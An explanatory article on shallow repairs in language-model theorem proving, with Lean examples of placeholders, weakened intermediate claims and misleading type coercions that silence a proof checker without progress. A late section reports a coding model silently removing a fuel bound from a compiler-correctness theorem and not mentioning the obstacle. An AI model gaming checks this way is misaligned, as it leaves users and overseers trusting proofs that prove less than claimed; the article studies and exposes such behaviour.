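# Shallow repairs that silence a proof-checker error without mathematical progress

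## How proof checkers report errors and what counts as a repair

A shallow repair is an edit to a faulty computer-checked proof that removes the error message but brings the proof no closer to completion. Such edits occur when language models write proofs for a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle that checks every step of a mathematical argument in a formal language. When the assistant rejects a proof, it returns an error message and the model edits the proof in response. This cycle repeats until the proof passes or the budget runs out. The message concerns one spot in the text, and a model can change that spot in many ways without supplying any of the argument the theorem needs.

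### What a proof assistant checks

A formal proof begins with a statement of the theorem to be proved. In Lean, the proof is usually a list of tactics. A tactic is a command that transforms the proof state, roughly one step of the argument. The proof state consists of the open goals and the hypotheses available for each. According to *Tactic Proofs* in the Lean Language Reference, a tactic either succeeds and leaves zero or more new goals, or it fails. The proof is complete when no goals remain. In an example from the textbook chapter *Proofs with structure*, the display first shows two equations about a and b above the goal a = 9, then adds b = 1 once the proof has established it, and finally shows "No goals". Facts like b = 1 are intermediate claims, which a Lean proof usually introduces with the keyword `have` and uses later. An obligation is any statement that still needs a proof before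 the original theorem has one.

Lean processes a file in stages, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*. A parser turns the text into a syntax tree. Elaboration then fills in the types and other details that the author left implicit, runs the tactics, and produces a fully explicit proof in a much simpler core language. Finally, the kernel, a small program, checks this proof against the rules of the logic. Because the kernel checks whatever the tactics have built, a bug in a tactic can produce a confusing message but can't make Lean accept a false theorem.

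Most error messages come from elaboration. *OProver* (2026), a proving system that passes Lean's raw messages back to its model, prints two typical ones. One is a type mismatch, where a term has a natural-number type but Lean expected a real number. The other reports that the tactic `linarith`, which does linear arithmetic, "failed to find a contradiction" from the hypotheses x ≤ y and y ≤ 0. These hypotheses are consistent, since x = y = 0 satisfies both. So the message lists the available facts and shows that they were not enough, but it does not show whether another fact would close the goal or the proof took a wrong turn earlier.

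Proof checkers' error messages are coarse. *Compile to Compress* (2026) grouped the errors of two provers on four benchmarks, after masking variable names and proof states, and found that a few error types account for most failed attempts. The paper presents this as an advantage because a model can learn how to respond to a type of error and apply that response to new problems. But if many different failures produce the same message, a response learned from the message will often do little to supply the missing argument.

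Repairs can also use a placeholder, `sorry` in Lean or `admit` in Rocq, which lets checking continue although a proof is missing. Mathlib Manual's *Control flow* describes `sorry` as a temporary stand-in that closes the current goal and triggers a warning rather than an error. The axiom behind it, `sorryAx`, can prove any statement, and Lean's documentation says that finished proofs should not use it. The documentation of the company Axiom Math includes a sample report on a file that uses `sorry` to prove a false statement, that any proposition implies any other. The report lists no errors, and the placeholders appear only under warnings.

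Placeholders have legitimate uses. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics, permits them while its theorem statements are being written, and notes that compiling at that stage validates the statement and its interface, not a completed proof.

### The repair task

The basic repair task is to produce a corrected proof from a theorem statement, a failed proof and the error message. *Baldur* (First, Ringer and colleagues, 2023) set up an early language-model version for Isabelle. In its worked example, the model tried to prove a fact about sums over a set by induction without first separating finite sets from infinite ones, and Isabelle returned the error "Unable to figure out induct rule" at line 1. The researchers trained a repair model on failed attempts of this kind, with the human-written proof as the target. Repair proved an additional 1.5% of the benchmark's theorems, even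 after they controlled for the extra computation.

In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) assembled about 260,000 failed proofs, each with its error message, its proof state and a correct counterpart. They made the failed proofs by altering about 39,000 correct ones. They swapped one theorem for a similar one, swapped tactics, or had a language model rewrite one or more lines, and kept the results that no longer compiled. They observe that swapping a theorem may cause an error later in the proof, far from the swap. In *Fix, Not Just Resample*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) repair single steps, using a model that receives one rejected tactic with its error message and rewrites that tactic in place.

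The criterion for a successful repair varies between set-ups. Wang and colleagues count a repair as successful if the output compiles. Under a literal reading of that criterion, a proof containing `sorry` would pass, so the criterion also needs a ban on placeholders. For a single step, the corresponding criterion would be that the tactic now runs, which is weaker still.

### A running example

Take the claim that x² − 2x + 2 ≥ 1 for every real number x. A model might write this proof:

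```lean
theorem target (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 - 2 * x + 2 ≥ 1 := by
  have key : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 - 2 * x + 1 := by positivity
  linarith
```

The plan is sound because the intermediate claim `key` is true and adding 1 to both sides gives the theorem. The last line does this with `linarith`, which works by contradiction. According to the documentation of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, `linarith` assumes the opposite of the goal and looks for a combination of inequalities that cannot hold. Here the opposite of the goal is x² − 2x + 2 < 1, and adding this to `key` gives the contradiction 2 < 2.

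The error comes from the tactic chosen for `key`. `positivity` proves that an expression is positive, nonnegative or nonzero by taking it apart, and for a sum it must succeed on both parts, here x² − 2x and 1. Mathlib has a rule for a difference a − b, but it applies only if the hypotheses already contain a comparison such as b ≤ a, and this proof has none. In Pechersky's thread *positivity on nat and fin* (2022), the Lean contributor Mario Carneiro described the tactic's scope as what is "structurally obvious" from the term, which generally excludes subtraction. A more sophisticated version of the same method would also fail, because x² − 2x is negative for every x between 0 and 2, and only its sum with 1 is always nonnegative.

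Lean reports one error, "failed to prove positivity/nonnegativity/nonzeroness", on the `key` line. It reports no error on the last line because it recovers from the failure and checks the rest as though `key` had been proved. Four edits make the reported error disappear.

Edit A supplies the missing argument. The polynomial in `key` is (x − 1)² expanded, and a square is never negative (`sq_nonneg` in Mathlib).

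```lean
theorem target (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 - 2 * x + 2 ≥ 1 := by
  have key : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 - 2 * x + 1 := by
    nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - 1)]
  linarith
```

The tactic `nlinarith` extends `linarith` with some preprocessing for squares and products. Given the fact in brackets, it needs to do little more than expand the square. Lean accepts the whole theorem and gives no warning.

Edit B keeps the tactic and changes the claim.

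```lean
theorem target (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 - 2 * x + 2 ≥ 1 := by
  have key : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 := by positivity
  linarith
```

Now `positivity` succeeds, since an even power is an easy case for it, and the error on the second line is gone. A new error appears on the third line, where `linarith` no longer finds a contradiction. It treats x² and x as unrelated quantities, and if x² is set to 0 and x to 1, both the new `key` and the opposite of the goal hold. The weaker claim on the second line of edit B is true but doesn't help prove the goal. Kim and Yun (2026) turn Lean's verdicts on single tactics into training rewards in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. They make the general point that a tactic without an error is locally sound, even if it contributes nothing to closing the proof.

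Edit C brings in a helper fact, a new claim whose job is to support the failing step, and leaves it unproved.

```lean
theorem target (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 - 2 * x + 2 ≥ 1 := by
  have helper : ∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t ^ 2 - 2 * t + 1 := by sorry
  have key : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 - 2 * x + 1 := helper x
  linarith
```

The checker now reports no errors, only a warning about `sorry`. The helper is `key` with the variable renamed. Finishing the proof still requires finding the square (x − 1)².

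The warning is easier to miss if the helper is a separate lemma. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor then still puts blue double check marks next to the theorem, because the theorem's own text contains no placeholder. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap because it lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other lemmas, and the list would include `sorryAx`.

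Edit D looks much like C, with the "+ 1" missing from the helper.

```lean
theorem target (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 - 2 * x + 2 ≥ 1 := by
  have helper : ∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t ^ 2 - 2 * t := by sorry
  have h : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 - 2 * x := helper x
  have key : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 - 2 * x + 1 := by positivity
  linarith
```

The `key` line is back in its original form and now passes. According to Mathlib's source code, `positivity` also searches the local hypotheses when it can't make progress from an expression's structure, and `h` now provides the part on which it had failed. A model could naturally arrive at this edit by asking what the tactic lacked and asserting it. But the helper is false, because at t = 1 it becomes 0 ≤ −1. No proof can replace the `sorry`, and while the helper remains, the rest of the file is useless as a check, since anything follows from 0 ≤ −1.

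### Real repairs, shallow repairs and relocated errors

All four edits remove the reported error, but only edit A proves the theorem. The edits differ in which proof obligations remain after each one.

A real repair discharges an obligation or replaces it with others that suffice for it and are easier to prove. Edit A is a real repair because it discharges `key` and leaves nothing else to prove. A shallow repair clears the reported error but brings the proof no closer to completion. Edits B, C and D are all shallow. Edit B's new claim is easier to prove but does not suffice for the theorem. Edit C's helper suffices but is exactly as hard to prove as the claim it supports. Edit D's helper would also suffice if it were true, but it is false.

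The second half of the definition of a real repair is there because a good edit need not finish anything. Suppose the helper had been "for all t, 0 ≤ t²", again with `sorry`, and the proof had derived `key` by applying it to x − 1:

```lean
  have helper : ∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t ^ 2 := by sorry
  have key : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 - 2 * x + 1 := by nlinarith [helper (x - 1)]
```

This edit is a real repair with a placeholder in it. Like C, it adds an unproved universal statement, cites it, and leaves a warning, but it also contains the one idea the proof needed, and `positivity` can prove the rest on its own. A rule against every new `sorry` would reject this edit along with C and D, and a rule based only on errors would accept all three.

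An obligation that is trivial for one prover may be too hard for another, so "easier" needs a measure. A workable one is the completion probability, the chance that a fixed prover with a fixed budget finishes the original theorem from a given partial proof. Edit D reduces this probability to zero for any prover that keeps the helper. Edit C should leave it about the same, though that is a guess about provers rather than a logical consequence, since some prover might do slightly better on an inequality stated separately.

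Error relocation is a shallow repair after which the same missing argument causes a failure, or leaves a gap, somewhere else. After Edit B, the proof still lacks the square, and the checker reports an error one line further down. Edit C moves the gap into the body of the helper, where it produces a warning at most. Edit D also moves the gap to its helper, and it leaves the proof worse off because the square would have closed the original gap but cannot close the new one.

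Some edits change no mathematics at all and are still worth making. Suppose the model had forgotten a closing bracket:

```lean
  have key : 0 ≤ (x ^ 2 - 2 * x + 1 := by positivity
```

This line fails in the parser, so `positivity` never runs. Lean records proof states during elaboration, and the Lean Language Reference warns that a failed parse may leave it without information about the part of the file it could not read. The model gets an error about an unexpected symbol but sees no goal. Adding the bracket discharges no obligation, so by the definition it is a shallow repair. It does not relocate an obligation, though, because the bracket does not take the place of an argument. After the fix, `positivity` runs and fails, and the model can see the goal for the first time: 0 ≤ x² − 2x + 1 for an arbitrary real x. It then needs only one more idea to reach edit A.

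## Adding type annotations and coercions

Unlike adding a missing bracket, adding a type annotation can change which number an expression stands for, even though the annotation is only a colon and a symbol such as ℤ (the integers). An annotation that silences an error can therefore make a true claim false.

### How Lean chooses types

A numeral such as 5 has no fixed type in Lean. It takes its type from the context and, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Numeric Literals*, becomes a natural number when no other type information is present. The type affects the result of arithmetic because an operation on natural numbers has to return a natural number. Subtraction therefore stops at zero and division discards the remainder, as in The Lean Language Reference's examples 8 − 20 = 0 and 21 / 5 = 4. Similarly, 1/2 is 0 in ℕ (the natural numbers) but one half in ℝ (the reals).

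A coercion is a conversion between types, and Lean inserts many of them automatically. If a function takes an integer and receives a natural number n, Lean converts n to an integer. Lean's *Auxiliary elaboration functions* describes a special procedure for arithmetic. Lean first breaks the whole expression, including any parts in brackets, into its leaves, which are the variables, numerals and function calls that the operators connect. It then looks for a type to which every leaf can convert, taking into account the type the context requires, and puts the coercions on the leaves. So if n is a natural number, `(n - 5 : ℤ)` converts n to an integer before subtracting.

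This order surprises people. In *Coercions from Nat to Int*, Duchon (2024) asked the Lean community about the expression `((3:ℕ) - (4:ℕ)) + (2:ℤ)`. Duchon expected 2, because 3 - 4 is 0 in ℕ. Lean returned 1 because it converted 3 and 4 to integers before subtracting, despite the brackets.

A nested annotation forces the other order. The Lean Language Reference's *Coercion Insertion* explains that `((e : α) : β)` gives e the type α and only then converts it to β. In Lean's display an arrow, ↑, marks each coercion, and its position shows what Lean converted:

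| Written, with n a natural number | Elaborated | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `(n - 5 : ℤ)` | `↑n - 5` | −2 at n = 3 |
| `(n : ℤ) - 5` | `↑n - 5` | −2 at n = 3 |
| `((n - 5 : ℕ) : ℤ)` | `↑(n - 5)` | 0 at n = 3 |
| `(1 / 2 : ℝ)` | `1 / 2` | one half |
| `((1 / 2 : ℕ) : ℝ)` | `↑(1 / 2)` | 0 |

### What a type-mismatch message reports

Lean searches for a coercion before it signals an error, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Coercing Between Types*. A mismatch message therefore means that the search failed. The message identifies a term, its type and the type Lean expected. In an example from *Types*, a chapter of Functional Programming in Lean, a list of strings is passed to the function that joins two strings, and the message gives the list, its type `List String`, the expected type `String`, and the function call where the mismatch occurs. The message does not show which type the author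 should change, or whether a conversion would preserve the intended meaning.

Lean converts ℕ to ℤ automatically, so writing a natural number n where an integer is expected causes no error. Clashes between the two types tend to have other sources. One is using an integer where a natural number is expected, since Lean has no automatic coercion from ℤ to ℕ. Another is using a proof about natural numbers where a proof about integers is needed. For example, a proof that n − 5 = 0 in ℕ does not convert into a proof that n − 5 = 0 in ℤ, and it shouldn't, because only the first equation is true when n = 3.

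Lean does not report every type problem as a type mismatch. The Lean Language Reference's *Coercions* defines a type of binary numbers, registers a coercion into it from ℕ, and shows that the numeral 9 still fails where a binary number is expected. Lean reports that it "failed to synthesize" an instance, meaning that it found no rule for reading numerals in that type. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) has separate categories for explicit mismatches and failures to find an instance, so a count of mismatches alone misses some errors that changing a type would clear.

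A type mismatch error can also omit the difference between the two types. Lean's documentation describes a case in which the found and expected types both print as `HashMap Nat Nat` because they differ only in details that the display normally omits. Lean has a routine that tries to expose such details. Without it, a model that copies the expected type from the message into an annotation may write a type that looks identical to the one already there.

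### Two ways to clear one mismatch

The following proof is missing a single inequality:

```lean
theorem back (n k : ℕ) (hn : 11 ≤ 2 * n) (h : n - 5 = k) :
    (n : ℤ) = k + 5 := by
  have h' : (n : ℤ) - 5 = k := h
  linarith
```

Lean rejects the line that introduces `h'` because `h` has type `n - 5 = k`, not the expected `↑n - 5 = ↑k`. The theorem is true, but only because `hn` forces n to be at least 6. Without `hn`, n = 3 and k = 0 would satisfy `h`, and the conclusion would be 3 = 5.

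A model can clear the message by moving the cast (another word for a coercion) to the outside:

```lean
  have h' : ((n - 5 : ℕ) : ℤ) = k := by exact_mod_cast h
```

The tactic `exact_mod_cast` belongs to the `norm_cast` family, which moves casts into a standard position. According to the Lean community's *Coercions*, it normalizes the casts in the goal and in the supplied fact, then uses the fact to close the goal. Here it removes the casts from both sides, and the resulting goal matches `h`. Lean accepts the line, but `linarith` now fails because it treats ↑(n − 5) as an unknown unrelated to n.

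The proof needs the equation ↑(n − 5) = ↑n − 5. Mathlib has this as the theorem `Nat.cast_sub`, which requires a proof that the number subtracted is no larger than the number it is subtracted from. In this proof, that condition is 5 ≤ n. The tactic `push_cast`, which moves casts inward, can turn ↑(a + b) into ↑a + ↑b unconditionally, but for a difference it needs the inequality. `zify`, which carries a fact from ℕ to ℤ, accepts the inequality in brackets:

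```lean
theorem back (n k : ℕ) (hn : 11 ≤ 2 * n) (h : n - 5 = k) :
    (n : ℤ) = k + 5 := by
  have h5 : 5 ≤ n := by omega
  zify [h5] at h
  linarith
```

After the second step, `h` is ↑n − 5 = ↑k, the fact that the first attempt lacked. This is a real repair because the mismatch came from a missing inequality, which the new proof derives from `hn` with `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on whole numbers. `omega` can also prove the entire theorem in one line, because it handles both cases of a natural-number subtraction. A prover that persists with `linarith` after the cast-outside edit therefore stays stuck, while one that tries `omega` next loses little time.

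To convert a/b from whole numbers to the rationals, `qify` requires proofs that b divides a and that b is not zero. For example, the formula n(n + 1)/2 for the sum of the first n positive integers has the same value in ℕ and in the rationals because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, and a proof that switches between the two types has to include that argument. No such argument exists for 1/2, since 2 does not divide 1.

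A model that has an integer `z` where Lean expects a natural number can write `z.toNat`, which clears the error but silently replaces every negative `z` with 0. The tactic `lift z to ℕ` is safer. It also makes `z` a natural number, but unless the user supplies a proof that `z ≥ 0`, it adds that inequality to the open goals, where the model can see it.

In mathematical analysis, the condition for a safe coercion is usually that the value is finite. *MA-ProofBench* (2026) found that the most common type error in that field is confusing ℝ with `ENNReal`, the nonnegative reals together with infinity, which Mathlib uses for lengths, areas and other measures. The function `ENNReal.toReal` removes the mismatch, but it sends infinity to 0. For example, a set of length 1 on the real line satisfies 1 ≤ ∞, because the whole line has infinite length. If a model applies `toReal` to both sides, the statement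 becomes 1 ≤ 0, which is false.

If the coercion arrow is outside a subtraction or division but must be inside for later steps, the annotation has exposed an obligation of this kind, and the side condition is still unproved. The next step is to state that condition as a separate goal and try to prove it from the hypotheses, using `omega` for an inequality such as 5 ≤ n.

### When the annotation is the whole fix

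Some type mismatches don't reflect a mathematical problem. The Lean reference gives the example `n.bdiv 2` for a natural number n, which fails because Lean looks for `bdiv` among the functions on natural numbers, and the function exists only for integers. Writing `(n : Int).bdiv 2` fully fixes the error, because every natural number is an integer and the conversion leaves nothing to prove.

*Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (Xie and Wang, 2026) shows a similar edit in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. In the worked example, an assertion about the part of a sequence from 0 to `index` failed, and the system's repair agent changed `index` to `index as int`, leaving the mathematical claim the same. Xie and Wang also instruct the agent to put brackets around each conversion when several conversions together produce misleading messages.

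An edit of this sort is easy to check. In the elaborated statement, the new arrow should apply to a single variable or to an expression built only from sums and products, because casts distribute over these without conditions. Lean should then accept the complete proof, with the theorem's statement unchanged and no placeholder. The goal display usually shows enough detail to check the arrow, but if it doesn't, `#print` with the option `pp.all` shows every hidden conversion in full.

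### When the annotation changes the claim

An annotation can also make a claim so weak that it becomes useless. Suppose a proof needs n − 5 ≥ 0 in the integers, which is another way of writing 5 ≤ n, and `positivity` fails on it because of the subtraction. This version passes:

```lean
  have pos : (0 : ℤ) ≤ ((n - 5 : ℕ) : ℤ) := by positivity
```

It passes for every n, including n = 3, because a natural number is never negative. For the same reason it gives no information about n. Searching for a counterexample to the new claim would find nothing, since the claim is true. The test that works is to evaluate the old and new expressions side by side at a few small values. At n = 3 they give −2 and 0. (Weakened claims that involve no types raise the same problem, and the next section takes them up.)

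False claims are easier to catch. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) collects several from benchmarks for Lean provers. One theorem states that, for t between 1 and 6, P = t² − 12t + 180 equals 160 exactly when t = 2. But t is in ℕ, where 4 − 24 gives 0, so substituting t = 2 gives P = 180 and refutes the theorem. P is 180 throughout the range, because t² is always smaller than 12t there.

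The Lean version of problem 5164 in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, reverses the inclusion in the original problem. The original compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole numbers a and b. M is {2, 5, 10, 17, ...}, and N contains all of these and also 1, so M is strictly contained in N. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so b = 1, 2, 3 and 4 all give 5. N becomes {5, 10, 17, ...}, which is strictly contained in M.

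One annotation would correct that statement. If the definition of N reads `(x : ℤ) = b ^ 2 - 4 * b + 5`, Lean converts each b to an integer first, so the subtraction takes place in ℤ. Writing `((b ^ 2 - 4 * b + 5 : ℕ) : ℤ)` on the right-hand side would also type-check, but the subtraction would still take place in ℕ and the statement would remain false.

When a theorem involves division, annotating too many terms can make it false, just as annotating too few can. Another benchmark theorem states that 5 is the smallest n with 1/2 < n/9. In ℕ, 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9, so the correct answer for the Lean statement is 9. Annotating the fraction as `(1 / 2 : ℝ)` and keeping n a natural number restores the intended problem. If n is also made a real number, the statement is false again, because there is no smallest real number greater than 4.5.

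All three errors are in theorem statements, so a model that may edit only the proof cannot fix them. *FormalRx* (2026), which classifies mistakes in translations from ordinary mathematics to Lean, has a category for truncation errors and notes that they are easy to overlook because the code compiles. Lean's cast tactics convert types within a proof, but no tactic can repair a wrong statement. However, a model often writes its own statements after `have` in a proof, and it can introduce or correct such errors there.

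### How common these mistakes are

The share of failures due to type errors varies widely across studies. *Magenta* (2026), a system that connects mathematical reasoning with Lean verification, ran two provers on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Type or coercion mismatches were the main error in 45.92% of the failed outer rounds of one prover, Codex. For the other, Leanstral, they accounted for 6.70% of the errors in its internal exchanges with Lean and for none of its failed outer rounds. Some of this difference may come from where the errors were visible, and the paper warns that outer rounds are not interchangeable units of effort. *MA-ProofBench* found a fairly stable rate of type errors across models and difficulty levels.

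*CAM-Bench* attributes 50.8% of the failures of its baseline models, which had 32 attempts per problem, to "formal representation and type discipline". For two agentic systems, the shares were 45.6% and 38.7%. The category includes missing annotations, mismatches and failed coercions, but also wrong dimensions, missing assumptions about algebraic structure, and unresolved side conditions. These percentages therefore don't show how many of the failures an annotation alone would fix.

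Counts of error messages also miss every bad cast that compiles. The best evidence on those is the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues. They wrote programs that check Lean statements for known hazards and ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. For each natural-number subtraction a − b, one program tries to prove b ≤ a from the hypotheses and reports the subtraction only if the proof fails. It reported 796 subtractions, and a separate check reported 538 divisions that may truncate. The full version of FormalMath accounts for 582 of the subtractions and 423 of the divisions.

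These totals overstate the number of distinct errors. Several of the 13 versions are copies or subsets of the same benchmark, and some of the reported expressions are harmless. The automatic proof attempts find only about 60% of the valid guards, the conditions that make an operation safe. Of 55 warnings from the benchmark ProverBench that were labelled by hand, 42 were real problems, although that sample included subtraction, division by zero, and functions such as square roots applied outside their proper domain. The audit covers theorem statements, which in most benchmarks began as machine translations of ordinary mathematics. It does not measure how often models make the same mistake within a proof.

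Another program searches for counterexamples by trying small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. Across all its checks, the audit produced 398 findings with a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was unprovable or its hypotheses contradictory. The researchers corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover could prove the originals, whatever it changed in its proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved three of the corrected statements, and Kimina-Prover-8B proved two.

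## Weakening or restating intermediate claims

A prover usually may not change the theorem, but it can rewrite any statement it introduced itself. Edit B did this by replacing 0 ≤ x² − 2x + 1 with 0 ≤ x².

### Why Lean accepts a changed claim

Benchmarks explicitly forbid changes to the theorem statement. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on 500 proof tasks from software-verification projects and gave them up to three rounds to repair each failed attempt. Its repair prompt lets the model change both the statement and the proof of a lemma, but only the proof of the theorem, and tells it to solve errors "instead of avoiding them". In its test of two agent systems, *CAM-Bench* also requires existing definitions to stay the same, since changing a definition can change what a theorem means even if the theorem's text stays the same.

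A `have` has no comparable protection. When Lean reaches `have key : P := ...`, it checks that the proof establishes P and then adds P to the hypotheses. It does not compare P with the claim in the previous draft or check at that line whether P helps prove the goal.

To prove a goal G from hypotheses H using an intermediate claim P, the prover must derive P from H, and then G from H and P together. Weakening P usually makes the first derivation easier and the second harder. If P is `True`, the first derivation is trivial and the second is the whole theorem, whereas if P is G itself, the first derivation is the whole theorem.

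Here, a claim is "weaker" than another if more work remains between it and the goal. The original `key` leaves one `linarith` step, while 0 ≤ x² leaves the whole missing argument. In strict logic, any two claims that follow from H are equivalent given H, so 0 ≤ x² is no weaker than 0 ≤ x² − 2x + 1, because both hold for every real x.

### Ways to weaken a claim

A simple way is to drop part of the conclusion. Suppose a proof about a number n ≥ 2 needs a prime factor of n, and the model can't get this line to pass:

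```lean
  obtain ⟨p, hp⟩ : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p ∣ n := by
```

If the model deletes the requirement that p is prime, the number 1 will do:

```lean
  obtain ⟨p, hp⟩ : ∃ p : ℕ, p ∣ n := ⟨1, one_dvd n⟩
```

Lean accepts the second version for every n, but the proof fails later, at whatever step needs p to be prime. Existence claims are especially vulnerable to this edit because their content lies in the conditions on the object. If one condition is dropped, a trivial object such as 0, 1 or the empty set often satisfies the rest.

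A model can also add a hypothesis. The claim in the running example is easy to prove for x ≤ 0, since x², −2x and 1 are then all nonnegative:

```lean
theorem target (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 - 2 * x + 2 ≥ 1 := by
  have key : x ≤ 0 → 0 ≤ x ^ 2 - 2 * x + 1 := by
    intro hx
    nlinarith [sq_nonneg x]
  linarith
```

Lean accepts `key`, but `linarith` fails on the last line because `key` is now an implication. To use it, the proof would have to show x ≤ 0, which is false for most x, or treat x > 0 as a separate case. That case includes x = 1, where the polynomial is 0, so proving it still requires the square. When a repair adds a hypothesis to a claim, the proof must establish that hypothesis wherever it uses the claim.

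Narrowing a quantifier has a similar effect. Suppose a proof needs the fact that 12 divides 4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20 for every natural number n. If the model inserts the bound n < 10, ten calculations prove the bounded claim, but they don't establish divisibility for n = 10. A proof of the full claim needs induction. The inductive step works because 4ⁿ⁺² + 20 equals 4(4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20) − 60, and 60 is a multiple of 12.

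Edit B implicitly narrows a quantifier by keeping only the case t = x of the general fact that t² ≥ 0 for every real t. The general fact is enough for the theorem because the proof can apply it to t = x − 1.

Finally, a model can replace the claim with something trivial that still looks substantial. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) describe two forms of this in *SAGE*, which they found while studying how to translate competition problems into Lean. One states that an integer n with n² + 1 = 0 either exists or does not. Lean proves this in one step by the law of excluded middle, without determining which half is true. The other states that there is a set S containing exactly the real solutions of x² − 4 = 0. A prover can take S to be "the set of x with x² − 4 = 0" and finish without finding any roots. Their stricter version requires an explicit list, so the prover has to write down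 2 and −2.

Both forms can also be intermediate claims. An either-or claim is a normal way to begin a proof by cases, but stating it makes no progress on either case, and the prover must still complete both.

### Restating a claim in other words

A restatement keeps the meaning and changes the form. Whether it helps depends on the tactics available. Here are two restatements of `key`, both equivalent to the original by elementary algebra:

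```lean
  have key : 2 * x ≤ x ^ 2 + 1 := by positivity
  have key : 0 ≤ (x - 1) ^ 2 := by positivity
```

The version with 2x on the left changes only the error message. `positivity` handles only goals that compare an expression with zero, so Lean now reports that the goal has the wrong form, and the proof still lacks the square. The version with (x − 1)² passes at once, and expanding the square then gives the theorem. This is a real repair because the restated claim supplies the missing argument.

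In program verification, most of the effort can go into finding a better way to state a claim. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Linux kernel, a function that converts a string of hexadecimal digits to binary. A pointer `src` moves forward two characters in each pass through a loop, and one obligation is to prove that it never falls behind its starting point, `osrc`. This is obvious to a reader, but the verification tool turns it into a long formula about memory regions, pointer arithmetic and integer overflow, which existing proof agents struggle with.

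The researchers' system, LemmaNet, first writes a short version of the tool's formula in terms of the program: if `osrc` ≤ `src`, then `osrc` ≤ `src` + 2. This version is easy to prove, but proving it doesn't formally prove the original, since no formal argument shows that its simplified model of C is faithful. LemmaNet uses it only to guide its search for lemmas and still proves the original formula. It also revises the lemmas in response to feedback from Rocq as the proof develops.

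One lemma in this example has an extra hypothesis, that the two pointers belong to the same block of memory. Another lemma derives this hypothesis from the pointer comparison, which is already available in the proof. So the extra hypothesis is harmless here, whereas nothing in the running example implies x ≤ 0.

Zhao and colleagues report that LemmaNet outperformed two earlier proof agents, AutoRocq and Copra, by 26.8% to 51.7%. That comparison covers the whole system, including the lemmas LemmaNet writes before the proof begins, so it does not measure the benefit of restatement alone.

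### A missing fuel bound

In short proofs like the running example, a weakened claim causes an error within a line or two, but in a large development the first step that needs the full claim may come days later. The clearest documented case is in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* by Paraskevopoulou (2026), who used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to try to prove in Rocq that part of the CertiCoq compiler preserves what a program does. That part rewrites programs into administrative normal form, in which every intermediate result has a name.

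Human experts had spent several months on a similar proof for a related transformation, and the model had that proof as a template. The model produced 7,783 lines of Rocq in about 96 hours; the human proof had 5,294. Paraskevopoulou wrote almost none of the model's proof by hand. She gave 114 prompts, which set the order of work and sometimes explained an argument in plain language. The model had no access to Rocq's interactive proof state and worked by editing files and recompiling them, which it did 872 times.

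The model's first version of the main theorem was already too weak. A compiled program consists of a piece of code followed by the rest of the computation (its continuation), and the theorem has to hold for every possible continuation, but the model left out this quantifier. The induction fails without it because, when a program evaluates e₁ and then e₂, the continuation of e₁ includes the code for e₂, and the proof must apply the induction hypothesis to that longer continuation. The model added the quantifier after Paraskevopoulou pointed out the problem. Weaker claims are usually easier to prove, but in an induction a stronger claim also provides a stronger hypothesis.

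The more serious episode concerned programs that never finish. CertiCoq's rules for running a program include a number called fuel, which decreases with each step. If the fuel runs out before the program finishes, the result is "out of time". A program that runs forever therefore runs out of fuel however much it starts with. The standard way to show that a compiler preserves this behavior is to prove that if the source program runs out with f units of fuel, the compiled program runs out with some amount of at least f.

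The claim depends on the words "at least f". As f grows, the compiled program must run out of fuel even when it starts with larger and larger amounts, which happens only if it never finishes. Without those words the claim is trivial, since any program runs out if it starts with no fuel.

For this transformation, the full claim is false under CertiCoq's existing way of counting steps. Applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source language and two after compilation. The source program therefore runs out of fuel when given two units, while the compiled program finishes with two or more units.

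The model did not report this difficulty. Paraskevopoulou found that it had removed the bound from the statement and filled the remaining obligation with the value zero. The change was discovered only during the proof of the top-level theorem, on the last of the five days. As in the prime-factor example, a condition was removed and a trivial number satisfied what was left.

When asked, the model explained the obstacle and produced a counterexample. Paraskevopoulou suggests that counting steps differently might make the full claim provable, and notes that the verified compiler CakeML avoids the problem by inserting instructions that consume fuel but do nothing else. The published theorem covers only programs that finish. This is also weaker than what the project set out to prove, but the paper states the restriction openly, so readers know not to rely on the missing part.

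This is one observation from one project, and the paper does not report how often the model changed a statement. It does show that a weakened claim can remain until a later proof depends on the missing part. If the project had ended before the top-level theorem, every file could have compiled with the empty claim in place.

### When weakening is the right repair

Some claims fail because they are false and so cannot be proved, such as the helper in edit D, t² − 2t ≥ 0. Adding 1 to the left-hand side makes the helper weaker and true, which gives edit C. The proof is still unfinished, but a prover can now finish it.

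A good weakening leaves a claim that is provable and strong enough for its purpose. A model can check the strength first by replacing the claim's proof with `sorry` and seeing whether the rest of the file still passes.

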